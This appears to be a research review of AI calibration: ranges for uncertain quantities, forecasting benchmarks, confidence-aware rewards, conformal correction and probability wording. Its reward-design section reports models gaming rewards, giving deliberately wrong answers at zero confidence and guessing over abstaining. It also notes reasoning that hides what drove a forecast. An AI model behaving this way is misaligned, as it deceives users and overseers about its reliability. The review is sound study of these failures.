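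Some of the news questions were easier than they look. Two of the three samples that Qin and Andriushchenko print had answers on record before the forecasting period began. Rich countries agreed in November 2024 to provide $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035, and the toll of the Air India crash of June 2025 had settled at 260 within weeks. The researchers tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall, but some evidently remained, and they raise the share of answers that fall inside the models' ranges. That share was about 86% when models stopped after one round of searching and only 65% when they went on to a fifth. The researchers think models kept searching when a question was hard. An official asking about this morning's earthquake is asking a hard question, because nobody has published the answer yet.

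Access to search helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most, and stronger models gained little. GPT-5.1's ranges contained 74.6% of the news answers with search and between 76% and 78% with background information alone. Hobor and colleagues also tested web search on 25 questions from each dataset. It more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and its gain could have been due to chance. The trial was small, but it suggests that a model can find a published figure for a slightly different quantity and rely on it too heavily.

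How often the truth falls inside a model's range also depends on the quality of the answers that researchers count as true. One of Hobor and colleagues' questions asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". The question as printed gives no cut-off for "extremely high", so a model has to guess the definition as well as the number. Sampling error matters less. If 40% of people have a trait, chance can shift the figure from a sample of 500 by about 4 points either way. Claude Opus 4.5's typical error was larger, at 23% of the true value, or about 9 points on a figure of 40%.

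FermiEval appears to have at least one wrong answer. It gives 10^13 as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres, and a square metre holds about 2,750 pennies laid in rows, so the number needed is about 3 × 10^14, some 30 times the recorded answer. A model that worked this out correctly and gave a sensible range would count as overconfident, because its range would miss the recorded answer.

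Bad answer keys can't be the whole explanation, however. Coverage was also poor in CausalDS, where the true effects are known exactly because the researchers generated the data themselves. One possible reason is that the benchmark gives models only noisy measurements of some important variables. A standard margin of error accounts for chance variation between the rows of a table, so a model that reports it unchanged leaves out measurement error.

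FermiEval is the closest match for a quantity uncertain by a factor of ten, but it tested the oldest models. Nobody has yet published a comparable count of how often the truth falls inside very wide ranges given by the strongest current models.

### Do models use only part of their own beliefs?

Epstein and colleagues found that asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the true answer. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Their proposed explanation, which they call the perception tunnel, is that a model has a reasonable distribution of beliefs about the answer but bases each response on a random slice of that distribution, as if the slice were the whole.

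Suppose the slice always contains 65% of the probability, and an official asks the model in our earthquake example for a 90% range. The model gives 230 to 4,600 if the slice comes from the low end, or 2,000 to 40,000 if it comes from the high end. Either range contains 90% of the slice, and so only 90% × 65% = 58.5% of the full distribution. A 99% range would contain 64%, and coverage can't exceed 65% at any confidence level the official requests.

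This predicts the plateau well, but the simpler theory that models make every range too narrow by the same proportion does not. If GPT-4o-mini's beliefs followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and its 90% ranges contained the truth 63% of the time, uniform narrowing would mean its 99% ranges contained it about 84% of the time, far above the 64% observed.

The news questions provide a second check, because Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The ranges widened as the stated level rose, but so did the gap between stated and actual coverage. Truncation would produce a growing gap. If a model's 90% ranges cover 75% of the true values, for example, truncation would give gaps of about 13, 15 and 16 points at the three levels, while uniform narrowing would give gaps of about 17, 15 and 12.

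But another explanation makes the same predictions as truncation. If a model is calibrated on 65% of questions and badly wrong on the rest, because it misread the units or recalled a false fact, its coverage will also level off at 65%. Wrong answer keys would have a similar effect. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model the same question many times. If truncation is the cause, the bounds should vary in a specific pattern, and Epstein and colleagues prove that the extremes of the repeated answers would recover the model's full range. A model that is confidently wrong would give nearly the same bad range each time. Epstein and colleagues report no such measurements.

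The researchers found some evidence that GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges leave out some of the uncertainty in its internal probabilities. When they built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible power of ten, the share containing the true answer rose to 85% for 90% ranges and 90% for 99% ranges. This also means that wrong answer keys account for only a minority of the original misses. However, the food experiment found that even models' internal probabilities could be far too narrow, so using them will not always produce better ranges.

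The results of Renda and colleagues are harder to fit into the theory, because working from a slice of a sound distribution can only make a range too narrow. Their models were overconfident about finance and health but underconfident about jobs, where the stated distributions were too wide. Truncation may describe what some models do on some questions, but it doesn't hold in general. Whatever the cause, researchers can widen the ranges statistically once they know how often the true value falls outside them.

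### Parity with the best human forecasters

These failures may seem surprising, because AI systems have become very good at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. In ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters, systems estimate the probability that something will happen. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms.

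The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and tests for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These results do not establish a difference, but they do not show that the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate either. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

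Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do discuss and update them. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute statistically adjusts for difficulty to compare their scores with the human ones, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that new systems enter every two weeks, so eventually one will pass the human mark by luck.

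Good Judgment also suspected that some systems mostly copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which is a good estimate of the probability, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating it. The comparison put every entry at a slight disadvantage because it used a price ten days newer than the one shown.

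The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI systems with professionals using more recent human forecasts, which it hid from the AI systems. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. The professionals had led by 20 points in the previous comparison, in 2025. Wilson (2026) reported in December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is well within chance. Good Judgment is right that the 2024 baseline is weak, but the two sides are also close when the human forecasts are current.

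### Why good probabilities need not mean good ranges

A yes-or-no question tests a distribution at only one point. Suppose one adviser has the earthquake belief used above, and another thinks the toll is almost certainly between 650 and 3,400. Both give a 78% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, so they would get the same score on that question whatever happened. But if the first adviser's belief is sound, the second adviser's 90% range would contain the truth only about 40% of the time.

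The penalties also differ. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The worst possible score is 1. An adviser who says 78% gets the same penalty whether the toll turns out to be 900 or 9. The interval score, by contrast, keeps growing as the truth moves further from the range.

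A yes-or-no question also gives the forecaster a number to start from. Asking whether an earthquake killed more than 1,000 people suggests a rough scale for the death toll, and ForecastBench's market questions also supply a price. By Dominus's count, half of those prices are within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which implies that the answer is almost certain. An adviser asked for a death toll has to estimate the scale without a starting number, and the news test suggests that models do this worst when the numbers are large.

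AI systems' skill at one type of forecasting question has not always transferred to another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal or superior to top humans on traditional forecasting questions. But he reports that AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

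The most direct evidence on numerical forecasts comes from Metaculus's spring tournament. The AI team trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.5 points on numerical ones, where forecasters gave full distributions. There were only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against relying on so few. The lead also doesn't show that the AI team's ranges contained the truth as often as they should have, since the professionals' ranges may have been too narrow as well.

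The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round and its first quantile questions for autumn 2026. A quantile question asks for the value that the truth has a given chance of falling below, so the answers for 5% and 95% form a 90% range. No results from either appear to be public as of early December.

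## How people and models can be trained or corrected to give honest ranges

People also give ranges that are too narrow, and feedback can partly correct this. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (written in 1969, published in 1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges on quantities such as annual egg production in the United States. The students were supposed to be 98% sure of each range, so about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside. For the groups that later received feedback, 34% did. After these students saw their results and answered new questions, the share fell to 19%, still more than nine times what it should have been.

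In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff put volunteers through 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. The volunteers stated probabilities instead of ranges. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

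The Good Judgment Project ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Every question was new, so the lessons carried over to new questions within world politics. But the forecasters gave probabilities for stated outcomes, so we can't tell from this result whether training would have widened their ranges.

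Changing how people are asked for a range can improve it more than training them does. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the truth 80% of the time would contain it only about 39% of the time at that width. People did better when they answered separate questions about the lower and upper bounds, perhaps because the two questions bring different facts to mind.

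In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided all the possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each bin. In a temperature-forecasting experiment, ordinary 90% ranges contained the truth about 30% of the time, while ranges built from the bins did so about 74% of the time. People who had used the bins also gave better ordinary ranges afterwards. For a death toll, the bins would have to span powers of ten, and whoever writes them has to know roughly where the answer might lie.

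Models don't get the same benefit automatically, since asking for complete distributions did not cure the overconfidence that Renda and colleagues found.

### Why marking answers right or wrong teaches guessing

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score is one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A student gets nothing for leaving a question blank but might get a point for guessing, so the best strategy is always to guess, however small the chance of being right.

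The tests that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

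p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

This scheme works better for questions with a single right answer than for death tolls. If 3,000 people died, estimates of 2,900 and 29 would both count as wrong, and "300 to 30,000" might earn no reward. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error. An adviser that works with factors of ten needs a reward that depends on its stated uncertainty.

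### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and then scored both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if wrong. The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second is the Brier penalty for misplaced confidence.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. The table shows the average reward for three strategies under three schemes.

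| Strategy | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, stated confidence 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, stated confidence 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, stated confidence 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model loses nothing by bluffing when only correctness is rewarded, but the combined reward makes honesty the best strategy. If the model states p for an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p². Because p² grows with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

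The researchers tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. On questions like those in training, which required combining facts from several paragraphs, the error was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 34 points.

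As with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers, much of the gain disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Across six other sets of questions, the average error was 21 points with the new reward, compared with 46 points after ordinary training. An error of 21 points is still large for anyone relying on the stated confidence. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

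A model rewarded only for calibration, as in the middle column of the table, gets the highest reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. A logarithmic penalty had the same effect.

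A reward that includes correctness can still fail if the penalty is too heavy. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, doubling the Brier penalty changes the average reward for an honest answer from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Giving up then earns a higher reward on hard questions. On one question set, this reward cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. It reduced accuracy to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did no visible harm on an easier set, so a developer who tested it only on the easier set would have missed the danger.

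Tan and colleagues worked out that a safe reward must favour honest confidence, and that a right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one given with almost none. Damani's reward just meets the second condition, because both answers earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the reward fails that condition because the right answer earns −1.

Some safe rewards also penalize overconfidence more than others. One that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one deducts about 3.6 points for a mistake made with 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 under Damani's reward. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less overconfident, but they can also be much less accurate. On the easier part of the difficult mathematics set, accuracy was 33% with this reward and 53% with a reward for correctness alone.

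### Rewards for forecasts

A proper scoring rule can safely serve as the whole reward when a model can't make itself wrong on purpose. An adviser that forecasts a death toll, for example, can't change how many people died. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used proper scoring rules as the whole reward for yes-or-no questions about news events. They trained copies of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, using a different rule for each copy, and tested them on 965 others.

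| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 points |

The five scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes. The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Beta(8,8), which improved calibration least, is most sensitive to errors near 50% and hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. This matters for ranges because setting the bounds of a 90% range means judging 5% probabilities.

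The small differences between the other rules may be due to luck, since only one copy of the model was trained per rule in the main comparison. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training from three random starting points, small differences in overall performance depended on the starting point.

None of these training studies taught a model to give ranges. Training could use the interval score for ranges, as it uses the Brier score for probabilities, but it is unknown whether a model that learned to give honest ranges for news statistics would also give them for death tolls. The results so far suggest that the skill would carry over only partly.

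### Widening ranges with conformal prediction

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its ranges afterwards. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to decide how much to widen its future ranges. A developer could use it with an adviser that estimates death tolls.

1. *Hold out answered questions.* The developer collects 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training and asks the adviser for a median and a 90% range on each.
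2. *Measure the misses.* For each question, the developer calculates how far the range would have to stretch, on a logarithmic scale, to just reach the truth. If the range is 300 to 30,000 and the toll is 45,000, the truth lies ln 15, or 2.71, from the median, while the upper bound lies 2.30 from it. The stretch is 2.71/2.30 = 1.18. A stretch below 1 means that the range already contained the truth.
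3. *Find the correction.* The developer sorts the 99 stretches and takes the 90th smallest.
4. *Widen later ranges.* The adviser stretches every new range by that amount.

The method works because, if the new question resembles the old ones, its stretch is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. This is true no matter why the adviser was overconfident, and the stretches don't have to follow a bell curve.

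Epstein and colleagues used a version that moves both ends of every range outward by the same amount. FermiEval records answers as powers of ten, so moving each end by 2 turns a range of 1,000 to 100,000 into 10 to 10,000,000. They calculated the correction from 500 questions and tested it on another 500, where it raised the coverage of the 99% ranges from about 65% to about 99%.

Despite their extra width, the corrected ranges also had better (lower) interval scores. GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from 238 to 109 for its 99% ranges and from 27.9 to 20.8 for its 90% ranges. These scores are in powers of ten, and an honest range of a factor of ten either way would average only about 2.5. The corrected ranges were therefore reliable but probably far too wide for most decisions. A single correction for all questions has to be large enough to cover the model's largest errors, and it widens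 the ranges on easy questions just as much. It also treats mistakes in the answer key as if they were the model's.

In the population study, the models' 95% ranges originally contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Conformal prediction brought this close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. Hobor and colleagues scaled each correction to the width of the original range, so wider ranges got larger corrections. They say that the ranges had to grow 2 to 5 times, but their formula extends the new range by 2 to 5 original widths on *each side* of the best guess, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. A range of 35% to 45% around a best guess of 40% could become 10% to 70%, or even −10% to 90%.

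They recommend at least 15 answered questions for each model and subject. By the ranking argument, that is too few for a 95% range, which needs at least 19. With 15, even a range based on the largest past miss has only a 15 in 16 chance, or about 94%, of containing the true answer. A 90% range needs at least 9 answered questions, and a 99% range needs at least 99.

### The earthquake range, corrected

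A developer who knows only how often the adviser's ranges contain the truth can still correct them, but must assume a shape for the errors. For example, the adviser's 90% ranges might contain the truth 75% of the time, about the rate GPT-5.4 achieved on the news questions, and the developer might assume that its errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

In a bell curve, 75% of the probability lies within 1.15 standard deviations of the centre. The bounds of 300 and 30,000 are each 2.303 from the centre on a natural-log scale, so the true standard deviation is 2.303/1.15, or about 2.00, rather than the 1.40 implied by the adviser's range. An honest 90% range extends 1.645 × 2.00 = 3.29 either side of the centre. Since e^3.29 is about 27, the corrected range runs from 3,000/27 to 3,000 × 27, or about 110 to 81,000.

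The median is still 3,000, but other numbers the official might use have changed. The chance of more than 10,000 deaths rises from 20% to 27%, and the chance of more than 1,000 falls from 78% to 71%. The mean rises from 8,000 to about 22,000. An adviser that corrected its range but kept quoting its old mean would contradict itself.

The calculation also leaves out facts about the particular earthquake. If only 40,000 people were in the shaken area, 81,000 deaths are impossible, and the adviser has to impose that limit separately. The calculation assumes that the adviser is equally likely to guess too high or too low. If most of the adviser's misses come from tolls above the upper bound, the developer should correct each bound separately, because stretching both ends equally would extend the lower end unnecessarily.

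### Asking the model several times

Asking a person the same question twice and averaging the answers can improve a best guess. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), found that averaging two guesses made in one sitting gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking a second person, while averaging two guesses made three weeks apart gave about a third.

The width of the final range depends heavily on how the model's answers are combined. Suppose the perception-tunnel theory is right and the model works from a 65% slice of its beliefs each time. In the earthquake example, taking the median of its lower bounds and the median of its upper bounds gives 960 to 9,400, which covers no more of the model's full distribution than a single reply does. Epstein and colleagues propose taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds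 instead, which recovers the full 300 to 30,000.

Repeating the question will help much less if the model is confidently wrong. Damani and colleagues averaged several confidence estimates for the same answer and got only a modest improvement, because the estimates usually differed little. So although disagreement between replies is a good reason to widen a range, agreement is weak evidence that a narrow range is safe to use.

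Asking for several estimates in a single reply takes fewer model calls than asking for each separately, but the model can see its first estimate when it writes the second. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found no reliable benefit from this method. In one experiment, asking models to attach a weight to each estimate raised the average error on a probability problem by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for estimates alone. The request itself caused the increase, since the error was almost the same whether the weights were used or ignored when averaging.

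### Setting the width from the evidence

Another approach is to rely less on the confidence a model states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models without step-by-step reasoning, correct answers got higher numerical confidence than incorrect ones only 51% to 68% of the time (chance is 50%). Probabilities taken from inside the models did better, at 62% to 80%. If stated ranges behave similarly, a narrow range may mainly show that the model is ready to commit to its answer.

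Developers with access to a model's internal activity may be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct better than the model's stated confidence does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a forecasting model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The classifiers were substantially better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The model's written reasoning was less dependable. In 23% of the cases where removing a news article strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning did not change to reflect it.

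Outside users, who can't inspect a model in this way, can ask it to judge the evidence one piece at a time, as in *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The model starts with a prior, preferably calculated from historical data. It then reads each source separately, extracts what the source implies about the answer, and grades the strength of that evidence. Ordinary code turns the grades into error sizes and combines the evidence with the prior, giving weaker evidence less weight, as in the shrinkage formula for charities.

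Suppose past earthquakes suggest 300 to 30,000 deaths, and a local official reports 1,000, a figure the model estimates is accurate to within a factor of 5. Combining the two gives a median of about 1,400 and a 90% range of 380 to 5,400. If five news sites then repeat the official's figure and the code counts them as five independent reports, the range narrows to 550 to 2,200, even though the repeats add no new information. Chen and colleagues prevent this by grouping sources that rely on the same original and keeping one from each group.

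On questions with a fixed set of possible answers, their method cut the calibration error to 8.8 percentage points, from 18.4 with the ordinary method of having the model read everything at once. Without the grouping, the error was 15.8 points, and without the prior it was 21.3, worse than the ordinary method. Giving the ordinary method the same prior and averaging two of its forecasts reduced its error only to 14.7 points, so most of the gain came from judging the sources separately.

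The method also improved numerical forecasts for all five models tested, on a score that rewards both accuracy and ranges of suitable width, though the gain for one model was tiny. The study doesn't report how often the truth fell inside the resulting ranges. Grouping also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. In the first hours after an earthquake, for example, separate reports may all be too low because nobody has reached the worst-hit villages, and combining them would produce a narrow range around the wrong number.

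### Where corrections stop working

Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only if new questions resemble the held-out ones. A correction learned from company earnings is of little use for earthquakes, and one learned from an old model may not fit its replacement. The guarantee also doesn't hold for an answer chosen because it ranked highest. Even if every range were widened to achieve 90% coverage overall, the top-ranked option's range would still be less reliable than the rest because of the optimizer's curse.

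Even when the questions match, the promised coverage holds only on average. Suppose 80% of questions concern small disasters and 20% concern large ones. Coverage of 98% on the small disasters and 58% on the large ones gives 90% overall, but the adviser would be unreliable when the most lives were at stake. Separate corrections for small and large disasters would help, but the adviser doesn't know a disaster's size beforehand, so the developer would have to group questions by the adviser's own median estimate. Each group also needs enough answered questions. Even with 99, the true coverage can easily be 85% or 94%, depending on which questions the developer happened to hold out.

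For large earthquakes, those answers arrive slowly. The developer needs earthquakes that happened after the model's training ended, because the model may have learned the death tolls of famous earlier ones from its training data. Testing on those would make its ranges look better than they are, and the correction would be too small. Only about one earthquake a year kills more than 1,000 people, so collecting the minimum of nine answers for a 90% range would take about nine years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

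Some questions never get an agreed answer. The two surveys of violent deaths in Iraq differed about fourfold, so an adviser's range could contain one survey's estimate but not the other's. For the cost of saving a life, a developer can test the adviser only on parts of the calculation that someone eventually measures, such as the cost of delivering a net or the number of children who sleep under one, and widen those ranges if they prove too narrow. This doesn't catch errors in how the parts are combined, like those in the deworming spreadsheet.

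## What readers take from words, round numbers and exact numbers

An adviser with an honest estimate still has to express it so that readers understand it as intended. In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in a report that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

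In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had agreed on the sentence, but their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings. They first attached numbers to 11 phrases, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and kept five grades, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) through "probable" (75%, give or take about 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues laughed at the scheme and others attacked it, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes an early survey of such phrases in intelligence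 writing, which found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on the other phrases.

### Printing numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international body that assesses climate research, did adopt a table like Kent's. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the panel's table on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought its authors could have had in mind. The table below shows how many gave a range that fell entirely within the panel's definition.

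| Term | Panel's definition | Matched without seeing the definitions | Matched with the definitions a click away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it. Some of the sentences also had confusing double negatives, such as one saying it was "unlikely that there has not been" significant warming, but readers did no better on the "very likely" sentences, which had none. The volunteers' single best guesses were also consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended.

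Budescu and others later repeated the work with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numbers next to the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

The numbers that define a probability word have to be in the sentence itself. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, reports that only about half of readers look at a definition when they have to open a table or hover over a word to see it. Putting the numbers in brackets helps only partly. In one comparison cited in the review, brackets raised agreement with the climate panel's definitions from 28% to 54%, so nearly half of the readings were still wrong even though the definitions were on the page.

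### The case for numbers and the case for words

Dhami and Mandel describe a study of cancer treatments in which patients who saw a word such as "common" beside a figure expected more side effects than patients who saw the figure alone. One explanation is that readers keep their own idea of what the word means, and this affects how they interpret the number. Dhami and Mandel conclude that advisers should give precise numbers for important decisions.

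Words can carry advice as well as probability. "A small chance" and "unlikely" could both mean 20%, but the first phrase draws attention to the event happening and the second to its not happening. People are more willing to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase describes its chance of working, even if they think that phrase means a lower probability than the negative one. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. An AI adviser could therefore push an official towards sending rescue teams by choosing "a small chance" over "unlikely", without changing its estimate.

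Words cause a particular problem when they describe an uncertain quantity. People tend to use "possible" and "unlikely" for outcomes at the far end of a distribution, or beyond it. An official who reads that "a toll in the tens of thousands is possible" can't tell whether the adviser means a 20% or a 1% chance.

Words are also hard to calculate with. Dhami and Mandel conclude from research including *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (2021) that people average and multiply probabilities more accurately with exact numbers, and are more likely to guess with words. Vague numbers may not help, because in the same research people calculated no better with ranges of probability, such as 60% to 80%, than with words.

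The best-known defence of words came from the colleagues whom Kent called the "poets". They argued that his definitions gave language a false precision, and that many readers would take away only a general impression however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted that the second point was true and said he deplored it. In a 2007 report on Iraq, reprinted by Issues in Science and Technology, American intelligence agencies similarly argued that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Words also come more naturally to most people, and a vague word can cover a disagreement between experts.

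The worry about rigour confuses a probability with the quality of the evidence behind it. An adviser can give both, as in "20%, based on one unverified report". If the adviser leaves the number out, readers can still form their own. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts for the chance that bird flu would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. A group of technology experts gave higher figures, perhaps because they had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But a 10% chance of a disease that might kill 15% of those infected was reason enough to worry.

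In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) accept that numbers are harder for experts to produce and that people with weak mathematics may misunderstand them. But they argue that training can reduce these problems, while ambiguity is inherent in words. People with weak mathematics also do worse with probability words, so switching to words doesn't solve the problem.

Most of this evidence is about human advisers and the probabilities of events. It supports telling the official "about a 20% chance of more than 10,000 deaths" instead of "unlikely". It offers less guidance on how best to describe a quantity that could be anywhere from 300 to 30,000.

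### When a model writes "unlikely"

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested whether language models, which learn probability words from human writing, use them as people do. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

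The models ranked the words in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher probabilities. Their figures for "likely" and "unlikely" were about 5 points higher than people's on average. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people put at 37% on average. The human average is misleading here, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean nearly 50%.

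If a model also chooses its words on this scale, readers will take them to mean lower probabilities than it intends. An adviser that gives a 20% chance to more than 10,000 deaths and calls this "unlikely" might lead the average official to think of 15%. The same error would falsely reassure a patient who reads that a side effect is unlikely. According to the paper's abstract, models overstate negative words in particular, but the evidence for this is weak. The extra gap for negative words averaged only 2.1 points, was borderline significant, and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

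The researchers also checked whether models use words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to match it, and then separately asked what number that phrase meant. The larger models were fairly consistent, with an average difference between the two numbers of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some small models were not, with average differences of 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for GPT-5.4-nano. Answering "50" every time would have produced an average difference of about 25 points.

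An average shift of 5 points is small compared with the differences between readers. Kent's colleagues, who worked on the same sentence, differed by 60 points. The study also involved no new readers, and it tested the words in isolation, although people interpret them differently depending on the subject. A developer could make a model follow a fixed table instead, but if it used the climate panel's definitions, readers would probably err the other way and take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the model intended. Writing "20%" avoids both errors.

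### Round numbers and exact numbers

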